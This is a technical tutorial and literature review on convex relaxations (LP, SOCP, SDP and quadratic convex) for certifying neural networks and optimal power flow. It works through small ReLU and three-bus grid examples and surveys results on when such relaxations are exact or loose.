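# Convex relaxations for proving performance bounds on neural networks and power systems

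## How a convex relaxation proves a lower bound

Convex relaxation is a mathematical optimisation technique for bounding the answer to a problem that is too hard to solve directly. It replaces the problem with an easier one whose answer always lies on a known side of the true answer. Engineers use it to prove that a system stays within its limits for every allowed input, including untested ones. Researchers applied it to power flow in electricity grids in 2006 and, from about 2017, to neural networks, which are layered functions fitted to data, including some that now help run grids.

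Testing alone cannot give such a proof, because a test covers only the inputs someone chose to run. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* that even a deliberate search for damaging inputs can make a network wrongly appear robust, because a weak search can miss inputs that a stronger one would find. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) studied networks that predict the cheapest settings for a grid's generators, and computed worst cases up to ten times as bad as the worst that conventional methods had found.

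### The worst case as a minimum

Verification starts from a safety margin, a number computed from the system's behaviour that is positive when the requirement holds and negative when the system violates it. Verification is then a minimisation problem, because the system is safe if the smallest margin over all allowed inputs is positive.

A network that classifies images of handwritten digits gives each image ten scores, one per digit, and picks the digit with the highest score. Suppose an image shows an 8, and the allowed inputs are all images that differ from it by at most a small ε in each pixel. The margin against 2 is the score for 8 minus the score for 2. We minimise the margin against each of the nine other digits over the allowed inputs, and the classification is robust if all nine minima are positive.

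The grid example comes from Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*. After a disturbance, the rotors of a grid's generators swing against each other, and if they swing too far apart the grid loses stability. The margin is the transient stability index, 100 × (360 − δ)/(360 + δ), where δ is the largest angle, in degrees, between any two rotors during the swing. The index is 50 when δ is 120 and negative when δ exceeds 360. Simulating the swing is slow, so Su and Zhao train a network to estimate the index from the generator outputs and the loads. The allowed inputs are all values within a fixed distance of the forecast, since wind, sun and demand never match it exactly. A positive minimum then shows that the estimated index stays positive for every allowed input, but not that the estimate agrees with the real grid.

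Both minima are hard to find. The margin, as a function of the inputs, can have many local minima, and a descent method can stop at one without establishing whether a lower one exists. For networks of the common type described below, the problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Why a larger set gives a lower minimum

The first step in relaxing the problem is to write it with variables for the inputs and every intermediate quantity inside the system, and with equations that relate them. The feasible set contains every combination of values that satisfies all the equations and limits. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The feasible set usually isn't convex, which makes the minimum hard to find. A convex relaxation keeps the formula for the margin but enlarges the feasible set to a convex one.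 If the margin is linear, any local minimum over the convex set is also a global minimum, so solvers can find it reliably.

Enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum, because the point where the true minimum occurs still belongs to the larger set. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives the same short proof. The relaxation gap is the difference between the true minimum and the minimum over the larger set. A relaxation is tight when the gap is small and exact when it is zero.

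Some simplifications do not prove a lower bound. Grid planners often use the DC approximation, which replaces the AC power flow equations with linear ones. The AC equations link voltages to power flows in an alternating-current grid. The approximation assumes that voltages stay near their nominal values and that angles differ little along each line. *Comparative Evaluation of SDP, SOCP, and QC Convex Relaxations* (2026) describes it as an approximation, not a relaxation. Real operating points can fall outside the simplified set, so the simplified minimum may be above or below the true minimum and is not a guaranteed bound for the AC grid.

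A check that uses a relaxation can end in three ways. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the true minimum is positive too, and the system is certified. If someone finds an allowed input at which the real system has a negative margin, the system is refuted. If the relaxed minimum is negative and no such input has been found, the check is inconclusive, because the point that attains the relaxed minimum may be one that the relaxation added and the real system can never reach. *E-Globe* (2026) combines a search over real inputs, which gives upper bounds on the minimum, with a relaxation, which gives lower bounds. The program stops as soon as the upper bound is negative or the lower bound is positive.

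A relaxation can therefore fail to certify a safe system, but *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) stresses that it never certifies an unsafe one. Much of the literature calls such a method "sound".

Many papers instead maximise an error or a violation, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. Enlarging the feasible set can only raise a maximum, so the relaxation gives an upper bound, and the proof succeeds when that bound is low enough. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, maximise the difference between what the AC power flow equations give and what a network predicts. The network's error will never exceed an upper bound on that difference, and subtracting that bound from a tolerance gives a lower bound on a margin.

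Maleki and Adibi also maximise. For one image of an 8, they compute upper bounds on how far each other digit's score can rise above the score for 8. With some constraints left out, the relaxation gives a bound of 0.0355 for the digit 2, which is inconclusive. Restoring the constraints lowers the bound to −0.1793, which certifies that 2 cannot outscore 8. Both versions certify the image against the other eight digits, so the looser one fails on this image only because of the 2.

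### Two neurons worked through

A network small enough to check by hand shows where a relaxation loses precision. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU network stacks layers of these neurons, and its output follows a single linear formula across inputs for which the same neurons have positive sums. The example below takes its hidden layer from *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) but uses a simpler output.

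The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

margin = 2.5 − h1 − h2.

Both sums can take any value from −2 to 2, so each neuron can be on or off. Such a neuron is called unstable. Two unstable neurons give only four patterns, so we can check each one. If both are on, h1 + h2 equals 2·x1. If only the first is on, the total is x1 + x2, and if only the second is on, it is x1 − x2. All three are at most 2. If both are off, the total is zero. The total therefore never exceeds 2, so the true minimum of the margin is 0.5 and the system is safe.

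The crudest relaxation keeps only the range of each neuron's output. Each output lies between 0 and 2, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The margin can't reach −1.5, since both sums would have to equal 2 at the same input, which requires x1 = 2, outside the allowed range. The bound is loose because the relaxation leaves out the fact that the two neurons share their inputs.

A better relaxation keeps part of it. Between −2 and 2 the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, so h ≤ (z + 2)/2 for each neuron. Adding the two lines gives

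h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3,

and the margin is at least −0.5. The input x2 cancels, which the intervals could not bring about. The relaxed problem does attain −0.5, for instance at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with h1 = h2 = 1.5. Run on that same input, the real network outputs 1 and 1, and the margin is 0.5. The relaxed solution is no counterexample.

| Method | Lower bound | Relaxation gap | Outcome |
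|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for each neuron | −1.5 | 2 | inconclusive |
| Upper line for each neuron | −0.5 | 1 | inconclusive |
| All four patterns | 0.5 | 0 | certified |

The remaining gap of 1 arises because the relaxation treats each neuron separately, which allows both outputs to be half a unit too high at the same input. A different line would not reduce the gap, since the current one already touches the ReLU at both ends of the range. Adding constraints that link the two neurons, or splitting the problem into cases, can remove the gap.

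How much the gap matters depends on the system's safety margin. If the constant is 4.5 instead of 2.5, even the intervals certify the system, with a lower bound of 0.5. At 3.5, the lines certify it but the intervals do not. At 1.5, the system is unsafe, and the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 is a counterexample.

### Valid bounds before the solver finishes

Large relaxations can take so long to solve that the solver has to stop early. If the solver works by improving points inside the relaxed set, it may then report a number that is too high to be a lower bound, because every such point has a margin at or above the relaxed minimum. Solving the dual problem avoids this, since any feasible dual point gives a valid lower bound.

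One way to relax a minimisation problem is to replace a constraint with a penalty in the objective. The penalty is a multiplier λ ≥ 0 times the amount by which a point exceeds the constraint's limit. At points that satisfy the constraint, this amount is zero or negative, so the penalty does not raise the objective. Dropping the constraint also admits more points, which cannot raise the minimum. The penalised minimum is therefore a lower bound on the original minimum for every λ ≥ 0. This result is called weak duality, and the bound is called a dual bound. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the highest bound.

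In the two-neuron example, drop both upper lines, keep the ranges from 0 to 2, and use the same λ for each neuron. The penalised margin is

2.5 − h1 − h2 + λ(h1 + h2 − x1 − 2).

For λ between 0 and 1, its minimum is −1.5 + λ, attained at h1 = h2 = 2 and x1 = 1. At λ = 0 this equals the interval bound, −1.5. It rises to −0.5 at λ = 1, the best bound the upper lines can give, and decreases for larger λ. A solver that stops at λ = 0.5 returns −1, which is a weaker but still valid lower bound.

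Dvijotham and colleagues built a verifier on this principle. They call it "anytime" because the user can stop it at any moment and still have a valid bound. The verifier penalises violations of each layer's equations, weighting them by multipliers. A real network satisfies these equations exactly, so the penalties are zero at every real state and the multipliers can have either sign. The penalised problem then splits into small problems, one per layer, that are easy to solve.

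More solving time can raise the dual bound only as far as the relaxed minimum. In the example, no multiplier gives a bound above −0.5, which is the relaxed minimum. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, the best dual bound equals the relaxed minimum for a broad family of network relaxations. A higher bound requires a different relaxation.

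### Classes of problem and their cost

How tight a relaxation can be depends on the kinds of constraint its solver accepts. A linear program (LP) has a linear objective and linear inequalities, like the two upper lines above. Its solving time grows polynomially with its size, and solvers can handle very large ones. But a verifier needs a neuron's range before it can draw that neuron's upper line, and solving further LPs gives the tightest range. A network with millions of neurons would then need millions of LPs. The LP experiments of Salman and colleagues, on networks for small images, took more than 22 CPU-years. Most tools instead use bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that this takes as much computation as a fixed number of passes through the network.

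A second-order cone program, or SOCP, also allows constraints that keep the length of a vector at or below a linear expression. The simplest example confines a point to a disc. SOCPs usually take more computation than LPs of the same size, but the amount still grows polynomially with problem size.

In a semidefinite program, or SDP, the unknown is a symmetric matrix X that must be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The entry in row i and column j stands in for the product of variables i and j, so an SDP can express relations between pairs of neurons, or between pairs of voltages, that an LP cannot. However, a problem with a thousand variables needs a matrix with about half a million distinct entries, and the solving time grows even faster than the number of entries.

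A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. It is not convex, and it can describe a ReLU exactly. For a neuron of the example, add a variable β that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2β, h ≤ z + 2(1 − β).

With β = 0 these inequalities force h to be zero, and with β = 1 they force h to equal z. Allowing β to take any value between 0 and 1 turns this exact description into the single-neuron relaxation. Adding the last two inequalities gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the upper line again.

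Given enough time, a complete verifier always certifies or refutes the property, for example by solving the MILP to the end. An incomplete verifier stops at a relaxation and may return an inconclusive result. In the worst case, each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases a complete verifier must check, so twenty of them can mean about a million cases. Solvers usually discard most cases early, but complete verification can still be slow. According to Salman and colleagues, Reluplex, a complete verifier from 2017, could take several hours on one example for a network of 300 neurons.

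### What a tighter bound costs

Maleki and Adibi measured the trade-off on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network of 500 hidden neurons and ε = 0.1. An LP relaxation certified 42% of the images and an SDP relaxation 88%. An attack program found real counterexamples for 10%. Going by the LP alone, the share of robust images could be anything from 42% to 90%; the SDP narrows that to between 88% and 90%. It needed about 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor, while the LP ran so much faster that they left its time out of the comparison. (One table in the paper labels almost the same SDP times as seconds, but the text and the other tables have minutes.)

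How much the extra computation helps depends heavily on the network. On a second network, trained to make LP bounds tight, the LP certified 82% of the images and the SDP again certified 88%. Not every added constraint increases the number of images certified. On the first network, an SDP with some constraints removed still certified 88% of the images, taking 152 minutes per image. Removing one more constraint cut the time to 104 minutes, but the SDP then certified 42%, no more than the LP.

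Since one successful bound is enough, a verifier can try the faster relaxation first and use the slower one only on the images left undecided. Run in this order, the LP and the SDP together matched the SDP's 88%, taking an average of 191 minutes per image on the first network and 59 on the second. Speed is also important across the field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest that runs all tools on standard hardware and compares their scalability and speed.

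A relaxation with a smaller feasible set certifies everything that one with a larger set does, provided the solver finishes. In another of Maleki and Adibi's experiments, the LP certified 14% of the images, the SDP 22%, and the two together 36%, so the SDP must have failed to certify every image that the LP certified. They attribute this to the SDP solver, which often failed to converge.

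## Power flow relaxations from 2006 and the discovery that they can be loose

The first convex relaxations in power engineering were for optimal power flow (OPF), the problem of choosing generator outputs to minimize cost subject to the AC power flow equations and equipment limits. Carpentier formulated it in 1962, and operators rely on it for tasks such as scheduling generators and assessing reliability. The objective here is a cost instead of a safety margin, so a relaxation gives a lower bound on the minimum cost. If a local solver finds a way to run the grid for 105, and a relaxation proves that no way costs less than 100, a better solution could save at most 5. If the relaxed problem has no feasible point, the real problem has none either.

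### From voltages to products of voltages

In an alternating-current grid, the voltage at each bus (a node of the grid) follows a sine wave. A complex number v describes the wave: its absolute value gives the size and its angle gives the timing. Power is a complex number too. Its real part, the active power, does useful work, and its imaginary part, the reactive power, flows back and forth without delivering energy on average. The power that leaves bus j on the line to bus k is

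Sjk = yjk∗ (|vj|² − vj vk∗),

where yjk is the line's admittance, a fixed number that measures how easily it conducts, and ∗ is the complex conjugate. At every bus, the flows into the lines must add up to generation minus demand. These are the AC power flow equations. An OPF problem adds limits on generator outputs, on voltage magnitudes and usually on line flows.

The solutions do not form a convex set. If the voltages v satisfy the equations, so do −v, because reversing every sign leaves the products of voltages unchanged. At the midpoint between v and −v, every voltage is zero, so the grid carries no power and cannot meet any demand.

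Since the voltages enter only through products, we can treat the products as the unknowns, as Low (2014) does in *Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow, Part I*. Let W = vv∗ be the matrix with entries Wjk = vj vk∗, so that the diagonal entry Wjj is |vj|². The flow becomes

Sjk = yjk∗ (Wjj − Wjk),

which is linear in W. A voltage limit becomes a range for a diagonal entry, and the usual costs are convex functions of W. What remains hard is the requirement that W come from actual voltages. It does so exactly when W is positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, but the rank-one matrices do not, since the average of two of them usually has rank two.

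Dropping the rank condition gives the SDP relaxation, which Bai and colleagues proposed for general grids in 2008. If the optimal W has rank one, it factors as vv∗, and v is a global optimum of the OPF problem.

Jabr had proposed a smaller relaxation in 2006. The power flow equations use only the diagonal of W and the entries that belong to lines, so he kept only those, and for each line the condition

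|Wjk|² ≤ Wjj Wkk.

When W comes from actual voltages, both sides of the inequality equal |vj|²|vk|². The inequality describes a second-order cone, so the relaxed problem is an SOCP. For a grid with 1,000 buses and 1,500 lines, W contributes 4,000 real unknowns to the SOCP and a million to the SDP.

### A loop of three buses

Three buses joined in a triangle are enough to separate the two relaxations. Set all voltage magnitudes to 1 and let W12 = W23 = W31 = a, where a = exp(i·30°). Each of these entries has the angle by which one bus leads the next. The full matrix has the rows

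(1, a, a∗), (a∗, 1, a), (a, a∗, 1).

Every line satisfies the SOCP condition, since 1 ≤ 1. But no voltages can produce this matrix. Bus 1 would lead bus 2, bus 2 would lead bus 3, and bus 3 would lead bus 1, each by 30°, so going once around the loop would put bus 1 90° ahead of itself. The angle differences between actual voltages must add up to a multiple of 360° around a loop. Low calls this the cycle condition.

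The false point corresponds to an impossible flow. If the lines have no resistance, each carries the same active power in the same direction around the triangle, although no bus supplies or consumes any. In a larger problem, such a circulating flow can relieve an overloaded line in the SOCP at no generation cost, which makes the SOCP's lower bound too low.

The point is infeasible for the SDP because the matrix has a negative eigenvalue and so is not positive semidefinite. Its eigenvalues are 1 + 2cos(30°), 1 + 2cos(150°) and 1 + 2cos(270°), or about 2.73, −0.73 and 1. More generally, when all entries have magnitude 1, the determinant is 2cos(t) − 2, where t is the sum of the three angles, and this is negative unless t is a multiple of 360°. The SDP therefore enforces the cycle condition on this loop as long as the three lines satisfy their conditions with equality.

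The semidefinite relaxation can still accept false points when the off-diagonal entries are smaller than 1. If the three angles stay at 30° and these entries shrink from size 1 to about 0.577, the eigenvalues become 2, 1 and 0. The matrix is then positive semidefinite but has rank two, so no voltages produce it. Such points tend to have high losses. On a line with resistance, the power lost is proportional to 2 − 2r·cos(30°), where r is the size of the entry, so it rises almost fourfold as r falls from 1 to 0.577. An optimiser that penalises losses will usually avoid these points, unless some limit makes the extra loss worthwhile.

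Low proves that the SDP bound is always at least as high as the SOCP bound. On a radial grid, which has no loops, the two bounds are equal, so the SOCP is the better choice because it takes less computation. On a meshed grid, which has loops, the SDP can give a higher bound. A chordal relaxation gives the same bound as the full SDP with less computation, because it requires only certain overlapping blocks of W to be positive semidefinite.

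### Why exactness looked like the normal case

Bai and colleagues showed numerically that their SDP worked, but they did not establish when its solution would correspond to actual voltages. In *Zero Duality Gap in Optimal Power Flow Problem*, Lavaei and Low (2012) solved the dual problem and proved that the best dual bound equals the true minimum exactly when the SDP has a rank-one solution.

That condition is hard to analyse, so Lavaei and Low derived a second one that is sufficient but not necessary. At the dual optimum, the multipliers combine with the grid data into a positive semidefinite matrix. If zero is an eigenvalue of this matrix with multiplicity two, the relaxation is exact, and the optimal voltages can be computed from the corresponding eigenvectors. The multiplicity is two because rotating all voltages by the same angle changes no power flow. When each complex voltage is split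 into real and imaginary parts, as Lavaei and Low do, each optimal solution therefore belongs to a circle of equally good ones, which spans two dimensions. This symmetry also explains why their solver returned a rank-two matrix on every benchmark grid, although a rank-one solution existed and they could construct it from that matrix.

Lavaei and Low tested the SDP on the IEEE benchmark grids with 14, 30, 57, 118 and 300 buses, and it was exact on all five with their original data. They also tried several randomly generated grids, and their algorithm found the global optimum each time. Only the second condition required a change to the data. Some transformers in the test grids have zero resistance, so Lavaei and Low gave each of them a resistance of 10⁻⁵ per unit (a fraction of the grid's reference value) to connect all the buses through lines and transformers with resistance.

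People read this as a route to exact solutions, since the method runs in polynomial time and solved all five standard benchmarks to global optimality. Lavaei and Low proved that OPF is NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time relaxation can be exact on every grid unless P = NP. But they argued that the second condition "holds widely in practice" because resistances and inductances are never negative. They also proved that, without limits on reactive loads, a grid with given line conductances has an unbounded set of susceptances (the imaginary parts of the admittances) for which the relaxation is exact under all loads and limits.

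In slides from May 2011, Lavaei reported a global solution 15% better than a local one on a modified version of the 57-bus grid. He also said exactness would carry over to harder problems, including OPF with adjustable transformers and scheduling for renewable sources. *Comparative Evaluation of SDP, SOCP, and QC Convex Relaxations* still calls the work of Lavaei and Low a landmark.

Five benchmarks and some random cases were weak evidence about practical grids in general, though. Each benchmark has only one set of loads and limits, and those can affect whether a relaxation is exact as much as the power lines can.

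### The counterexamples

The first published challenge came in September 2011, a few months before Lavaei and Low's paper appeared in print. In *Examining the Limits of the Application of Semidefinite Programming to Power Flow*, Lesieutre, Molzahn and colleagues (2011) presented a three-bus grid on which the SDP is not exact because of a tight line limit. Gan and Low (2014), in *Optimal Power Flow in Direct Current Networks*, cite the result that the SDP is exact on the IEEE grids and add that it may not be exact when line constraints are tight.

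Congested lines are common and are often the reason an operator needs OPF, so the counterexample mattered despite its small size. It showed that tightening a single limit could be enough to make the relaxation inexact, which undermined the expectation that a realistic grid would meet the conditions in Lavaei and Low's theorem. The theorem still held, since it states when the relaxation is exact without claiming that every grid meets those conditions.

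In 2013 Bukhsh, Grothey, McKinnon and Trodden published *Local Solutions of the Optimal Power Flow Problem*, a study of grids on which OPF has several local optima. The SDP relaxation can be exact even when there are several local optima, a case Lavaei and Low had explicitly allowed for, but it is not exact on some of the grids in the study, including one with three buses and one with five. If the local solver's cost on such a grid is above the SDP's lower bound, the operator cannot tell from these two numbers whether the solver stopped at a local optimum that isn't global or the relaxation is loose.

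Molzahn, Lesieutre and DeMarco (2014) investigated where the gap arises by comparing the true and relaxed feasible sets of small examples and then examining models of large systems. Their results suggest that small parts of the network cause the gap, so it may be possible to repair a relaxation in those parts alone. Moment relaxations, a hierarchy of larger SDPs, close the gap on the small counterexamples but require more computation.

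*Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow, Part II* (Low, 2014) acknowledges the counterexamples for meshed grids but reports that the SDP relaxation is often exact in numerical experience. Low knew of no general condition that guarantees exactness on a meshed AC grid, apart from special cases such as a single loop of lines without losses.

### When a radial grid guarantees exactness

Much more is known about radial grids, and most distribution networks, which deliver power locally, are radial. *Theoretical Perspectives on Jabr-Type Convex Relaxations for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Riccardi, Bernardelli and Gualandi, 2026) gives a short proof that Jabr's SOCP can be loose on a radial grid only because it replaces the equality |Wjk|² = Wjj Wkk with an inequality. If a solution satisfies the equality on every line, it corresponds to a real operating state. The square root of Wjj gives the size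 of the voltage at bus j, and adding the angle differences along the path from a reference bus with angle zero gives its angle. There is only one such path to each bus, so the angles cannot conflict.

Low explains with two buses how that replacement can go wrong. Take a substation with voltage 1, joined to a second bus by a line with resistance 0.16 and reactance 0.16. Solar panels at the second bus feed in 1 unit of active power and no reactive power. Let u be the squared voltage at the second bus and ℓ the squared current in the line. Since power is voltage times current, and Ohm's law fixes the voltage change along the line,

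uℓ = 1 and u = 1.32 − 0.0512·ℓ.

These equations have two solutions. In normal operation u = 1.28 and ℓ is about 0.78, so the line loses 0.16·ℓ = 0.125 units. The other solution is a collapsed state with u = 0.04 and ℓ = 25, in which the line loses 4 units. In these variables the SOCP replaces the first equation with uℓ ≥ 1, which also makes every point on the straight segment between the two solutions feasible.

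If the objective is to minimise losses and nothing limits the voltage, the optimum is the endpoint of the segment where the current is smallest. This is the normal operating state, so the relaxation is exact. If the voltage may be at most 10% above nominal, then u ≤ 1.21, and the normal state violates this limit. The relaxed optimum moves along the segment to u = 1.21, where ℓ is about 2.15 and the loss is about 0.34. No real grid can operate at this point, because uℓ is about 2.6 instead of 1. The only real solution left is the collapsed one, which any sensible lower limit on the voltage excludes. With both limits, the problem has no solution, but the relaxation still returns a plausible operating point.

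An operator who trusted an infeasible solution from a loose relaxation could put the grid at risk. Lee, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) mention this danger in *Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasible Sets*. They instead construct a convex set inside the feasible set, so that every choice of generator outputs in it has a real operating state within the limits. A minimum over this set is a usable solution, but it gives no lower bound on the cost.

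Low groups the known guarantees for radial grids by the limit that must not get in the way:

| Limit | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|
| Power at the buses | For each line, some of the limits on active and reactive power at its two ends do not bind; the simplest case has no lower limits on the power fed in |
| Voltage magnitude | Upper voltage limits do not bind, and a change in the flow on one line moves all flows between it and the substation in the same direction |
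| Voltage angle | The angle difference across each line stays below a threshold set by the line's admittance |

The guarantees also require a suitable objective function, typically one that increases with losses or generation. Each guarantee's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The condition on voltages can be enforced by limiting the power fed in. In the two-bus example, leaving out the loss term gives an upper bound on the squared voltage, 1 + 0.32·p, where p is the solar power. Keeping this bound below 1.21 limits p to about 0.66, whereas the real grid could accept about 0.73 before reaching the voltage limit. The restriction therefore excludes a small part of the feasible set. Gan, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Exact Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow in Radial Networks*, prove that the SOCP is exact after a restriction of this kind, under a condition that an engineer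 can check before solving it. That condition holds on the IEEE networks with 13, 34, 37 and 123 buses and on two real networks.

It is less clear how often the guarantees apply in general. Riccardi and colleagues regard most of them as restrictive. Many proofs let a bus consume more power than its customers demand, which removes the lower limits on the power fed in but does not match a grid with fixed demand. The review also cites Christakou and colleagues, who found that several assumptions, particularly those that leave out voltage or current limits, do not hold in practical networks. Rooftop solar makes the voltage condition harder to meet, since it pushes voltages up and can reverse the flow on a line, as in the two-bus example. OPF is NP-hard even on radial grids, as Lee and colleagues note, so a guarantee that covered all of them would imply P = NP.

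### What loops add

On a meshed grid, a point can meet every line condition with equality and still match no set of voltages, as the false point in the three-bus loop does. A phase shifter, a device that moves the voltage angle on a line by an adjustable amount, can fix this. A shift of 90° on one line of the triangle would turn the false point into a real operating state. Low shows that ideal phase shifters on the lines outside a spanning tree (a set of lines that connects all buses without a loop) make a meshed grid behave like a radial one, so the radial guarantees carry over. Even if the grid has no phase shifters, an SOCP solution that meets every line condition with equality is the cheapest state they could achieve, so its cost determines the most that installing them could save.

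The other way is to put the cycle condition back into the model. Riccardi and colleagues organise about two decades of work on Jabr-type relaxations around this idea. Write each entry as Wjk = cjk + i·sjk, with cjj for the squared voltages. If the lines satisfy their conditions with equality, the angles around a triangle add up correctly exactly when

c12(c23c31 − s23s31) − s12(s23c31 + c23s31) = c11c22c33.

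At the false point, the left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is 1. The equation uses only variables that the SOCP already has, with no angles, and no variable appears more than once in any term. Riccardi and colleagues call such an equation multilinear. Mathematicians have studied convex relaxations of multilinear functions for decades. In their review, Riccardi and colleagues use these results to compare strengthening methods that different groups had developed separately.

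A large grid has too many loops to write an equation for each, but it is enough to write equations for a cycle basis, a smaller set of loops from which all the others can be assembled. Long loops are still difficult to handle because the number of terms in a loop's equation grows exponentially with the number of lines in the loop. To avoid this, Kocuk, Dey and Sun in 2016 added artificial connections that divide a long loop into loops of three or four buses, whose equations contain only products of two variables.

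These equations are themselves nonconvex, so a solver has to relax them, and the bound depends on how it does so. Riccardi and colleagues also point out that combining the tightest convex relaxations of each loop's equations does not give the tightest relaxation of the whole OPF problem. A relaxation gap can remain because a point can lie in the relaxed set of every loop and satisfy all the other constraints without being an average of real operating states.

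## Tightening power flow relaxations and what it costs

On a large grid nobody knows the true minimum cost, so researchers cannot measure the relaxation gap directly. They report the optimality gap instead:

(cost of a feasible solution − relaxed bound) / cost of the feasible solution.

The feasible solution usually comes from a local solver, so its cost may be above the true minimum. The relaxation's bound may also be below that minimum, and the optimality gap includes both differences. Tightening the relaxation can only remove the part that comes from the bound.

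### Envelopes for angles and products

Jabr's SOCP has no variables for the voltage angles, which is why it accepts flows that circulate around a loop. The quadratic convex (QC) relaxation puts the angles back. Coffrin, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2015), in *The QC Relaxation*, give each bus a voltage magnitude v and an angle θ and link them to the entries of W:

Wjj = vj²

Re Wjk = vj vk cos(θj − θk)

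Im Wjk = vj vk sin(θj − θk).

These equations are not convex. The relaxation replaces each square, product, sine and cosine with an envelope, a convex region that contains the function's graph over the range of its inputs.

For a product xy, suppose x is at least a and y is at least b. Then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ bx + ay − ab,

which is a linear lower bound. The other combinations of upper and lower limits give three more inequalities, and the four together form the McCormick envelope. If two voltages may range from 0.9 to 1.1 and both equal 1, the envelope allows their product to be anything from 0.99 to 1.01.

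The envelopes for sine and cosine depend on the limit on the angle difference. With a limit of 30°, the cosine lies between cos(30°) = 0.866 and a parabola that touches it at zero. The sine lies between two parallel lines, 0.966x − 0.006 and 0.966x + 0.006, with x in radians. Further McCormick envelopes bound the products of these terms with the voltage magnitudes. The QC relaxation also has a second-order cone condition for each line, and Coffrin and colleagues prove that the relaxation is stronger than the SOCP.

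The triangle from the previous section shows how including the angles tightens the relaxation. Suppose all voltage magnitudes are fixed at 1 and the angle differences are limited to 30°. The QC relaxation gives each bus a single angle, so the three differences around the loop sum to zero, and the sine envelopes keep the sum of the three imaginary parts below 3 × 0.006 = 0.018. At the false point each imaginary part is 0.5, for a sum of 1.5, so the QC relaxation excludes it. It also excludes the version with entries shrunk to size 0.577, which the SDP allows.

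Other false points satisfy the QC relaxation but not the SDP. One example has all three angles at zero, W12 = W23 = 1 and W31 = 0.866. It satisfies the QC relaxation because the cosine envelope includes 0.866 at an angle of zero. The point is false because the first two entries imply that all three buses have the same voltage, which would require W31 = 1. The SDP excludes it because the matrix has a negative determinant, −(1 − 0.866)² ≈ −0.018. Neither feasible set contains the other, so which bound is higher depends on the grid and its limits.

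Coffrin and colleagues demonstrate this on the three-bus grid with the tight line limit that Lesieutre and colleagues had used against the SDP:

| Angle limit | Local solution ($/h) | SDP gap | QC gap | SOCP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 5,812 | 0.39% | 1.24% | 1.32% |
| 18° | 5,992 | 2.06% | 1.24% | 4.28% |

Lowering the angle limit raises the cost of the local solution by $180. The SOCP bound stays at about $5,735 in both rows, so its gap grows by the full $180. The QC bound rises by almost as much as the cost, from about $5,740 to $5,918, because the smaller angle range tightens its envelopes. For example, the lower bound on the cosine rises from 0.866 to 0.951. Most grids don't have such strict angle limits in their data, and for those grids the QC relaxation may improve little on the SOCP.

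Since the two relaxations exclude different points, a model can impose both. *Strengthening the SDP Relaxation of AC Power Flows with Convex Envelopes* (2015), by the same three researchers, combines them this way. The combined bound is at least as high as either bound alone, but computing it requires solving an SDP with all the envelopes added.

### Equations for the loops

The strengthened SOCP of Kocuk, Dey and Sun, from 2016, reaches loop consistency without angle variables. After dividing long loops into loops of three or four buses, it needs two equations for each short loop. Riccardi and colleagues give them for a triangle, with Wjk = cjk + i·sjk as before:

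s12c33 + c23s31 + s23c31 = 0

c12c33 − c23c31 + s23s31 = 0.

A McCormick envelope then replaces each product. At the false point, the left side of the first equation is about 1.37 instead of the required zero. The envelopes allow some error in each product, but even when every c can range from 0 to 1 and every s from −1 to 1, the left side is still at least 1.2, so the strengthened SOCP excludes the point.

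Several forms of the loop equations are equivalent for real voltages but have different relaxations. In 2025, Guo, Nagarajan and Bodur imposed several forms at once and relaxed each equation's sum of products as a whole instead of term by term. According to Riccardi and colleagues, imposing several forms gave tighter bounds than any single form. Relaxing the whole sum is also tighter, but the number of extra variables grows exponentially with the number of variables in the equation.

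The SOCP also replaces |Wjk|² = WjjWkk with an inequality, which lets solutions fall inside the cone instead of on its surface, and loop equations do not fix this. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic Relaxation Framework for Global Solution of ACOPF*, cover the surface with many thin wedges and use integer variables to choose one. By repeatedly rotating and folding the cone onto itself, they can double the number of wedges by adding about one binary variable per cone. Their program starts with a coarse model and adds constraints only where the current solution violates the surface equation.

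Adding enough wedges makes the error as small as desired, but Tang and colleagues leave out the condition that angles must agree around loops. On a meshed grid, their solution could therefore satisfy every line's equation but be physically possible only with phase shifters.

### Shrinking the ranges of variables

All these envelopes narrow faster than the ranges of their variables. For two voltages between 0.9 and 1.1, the McCormick envelope is 0.02 wide at the centre. For voltages between 0.98 and 1.02, a range one fifth as long, it is 0.0008 wide, or 25 times thinner. The ranges in the data can often be shrunk considerably. *Certifying the Nonexistence of Feasible Paths Between Power System Operating Points* (Narimani, Davis and Molzahn, 2025) points out that the stated limits are often much wider than what the grid can reach, because other constraints take effect first.

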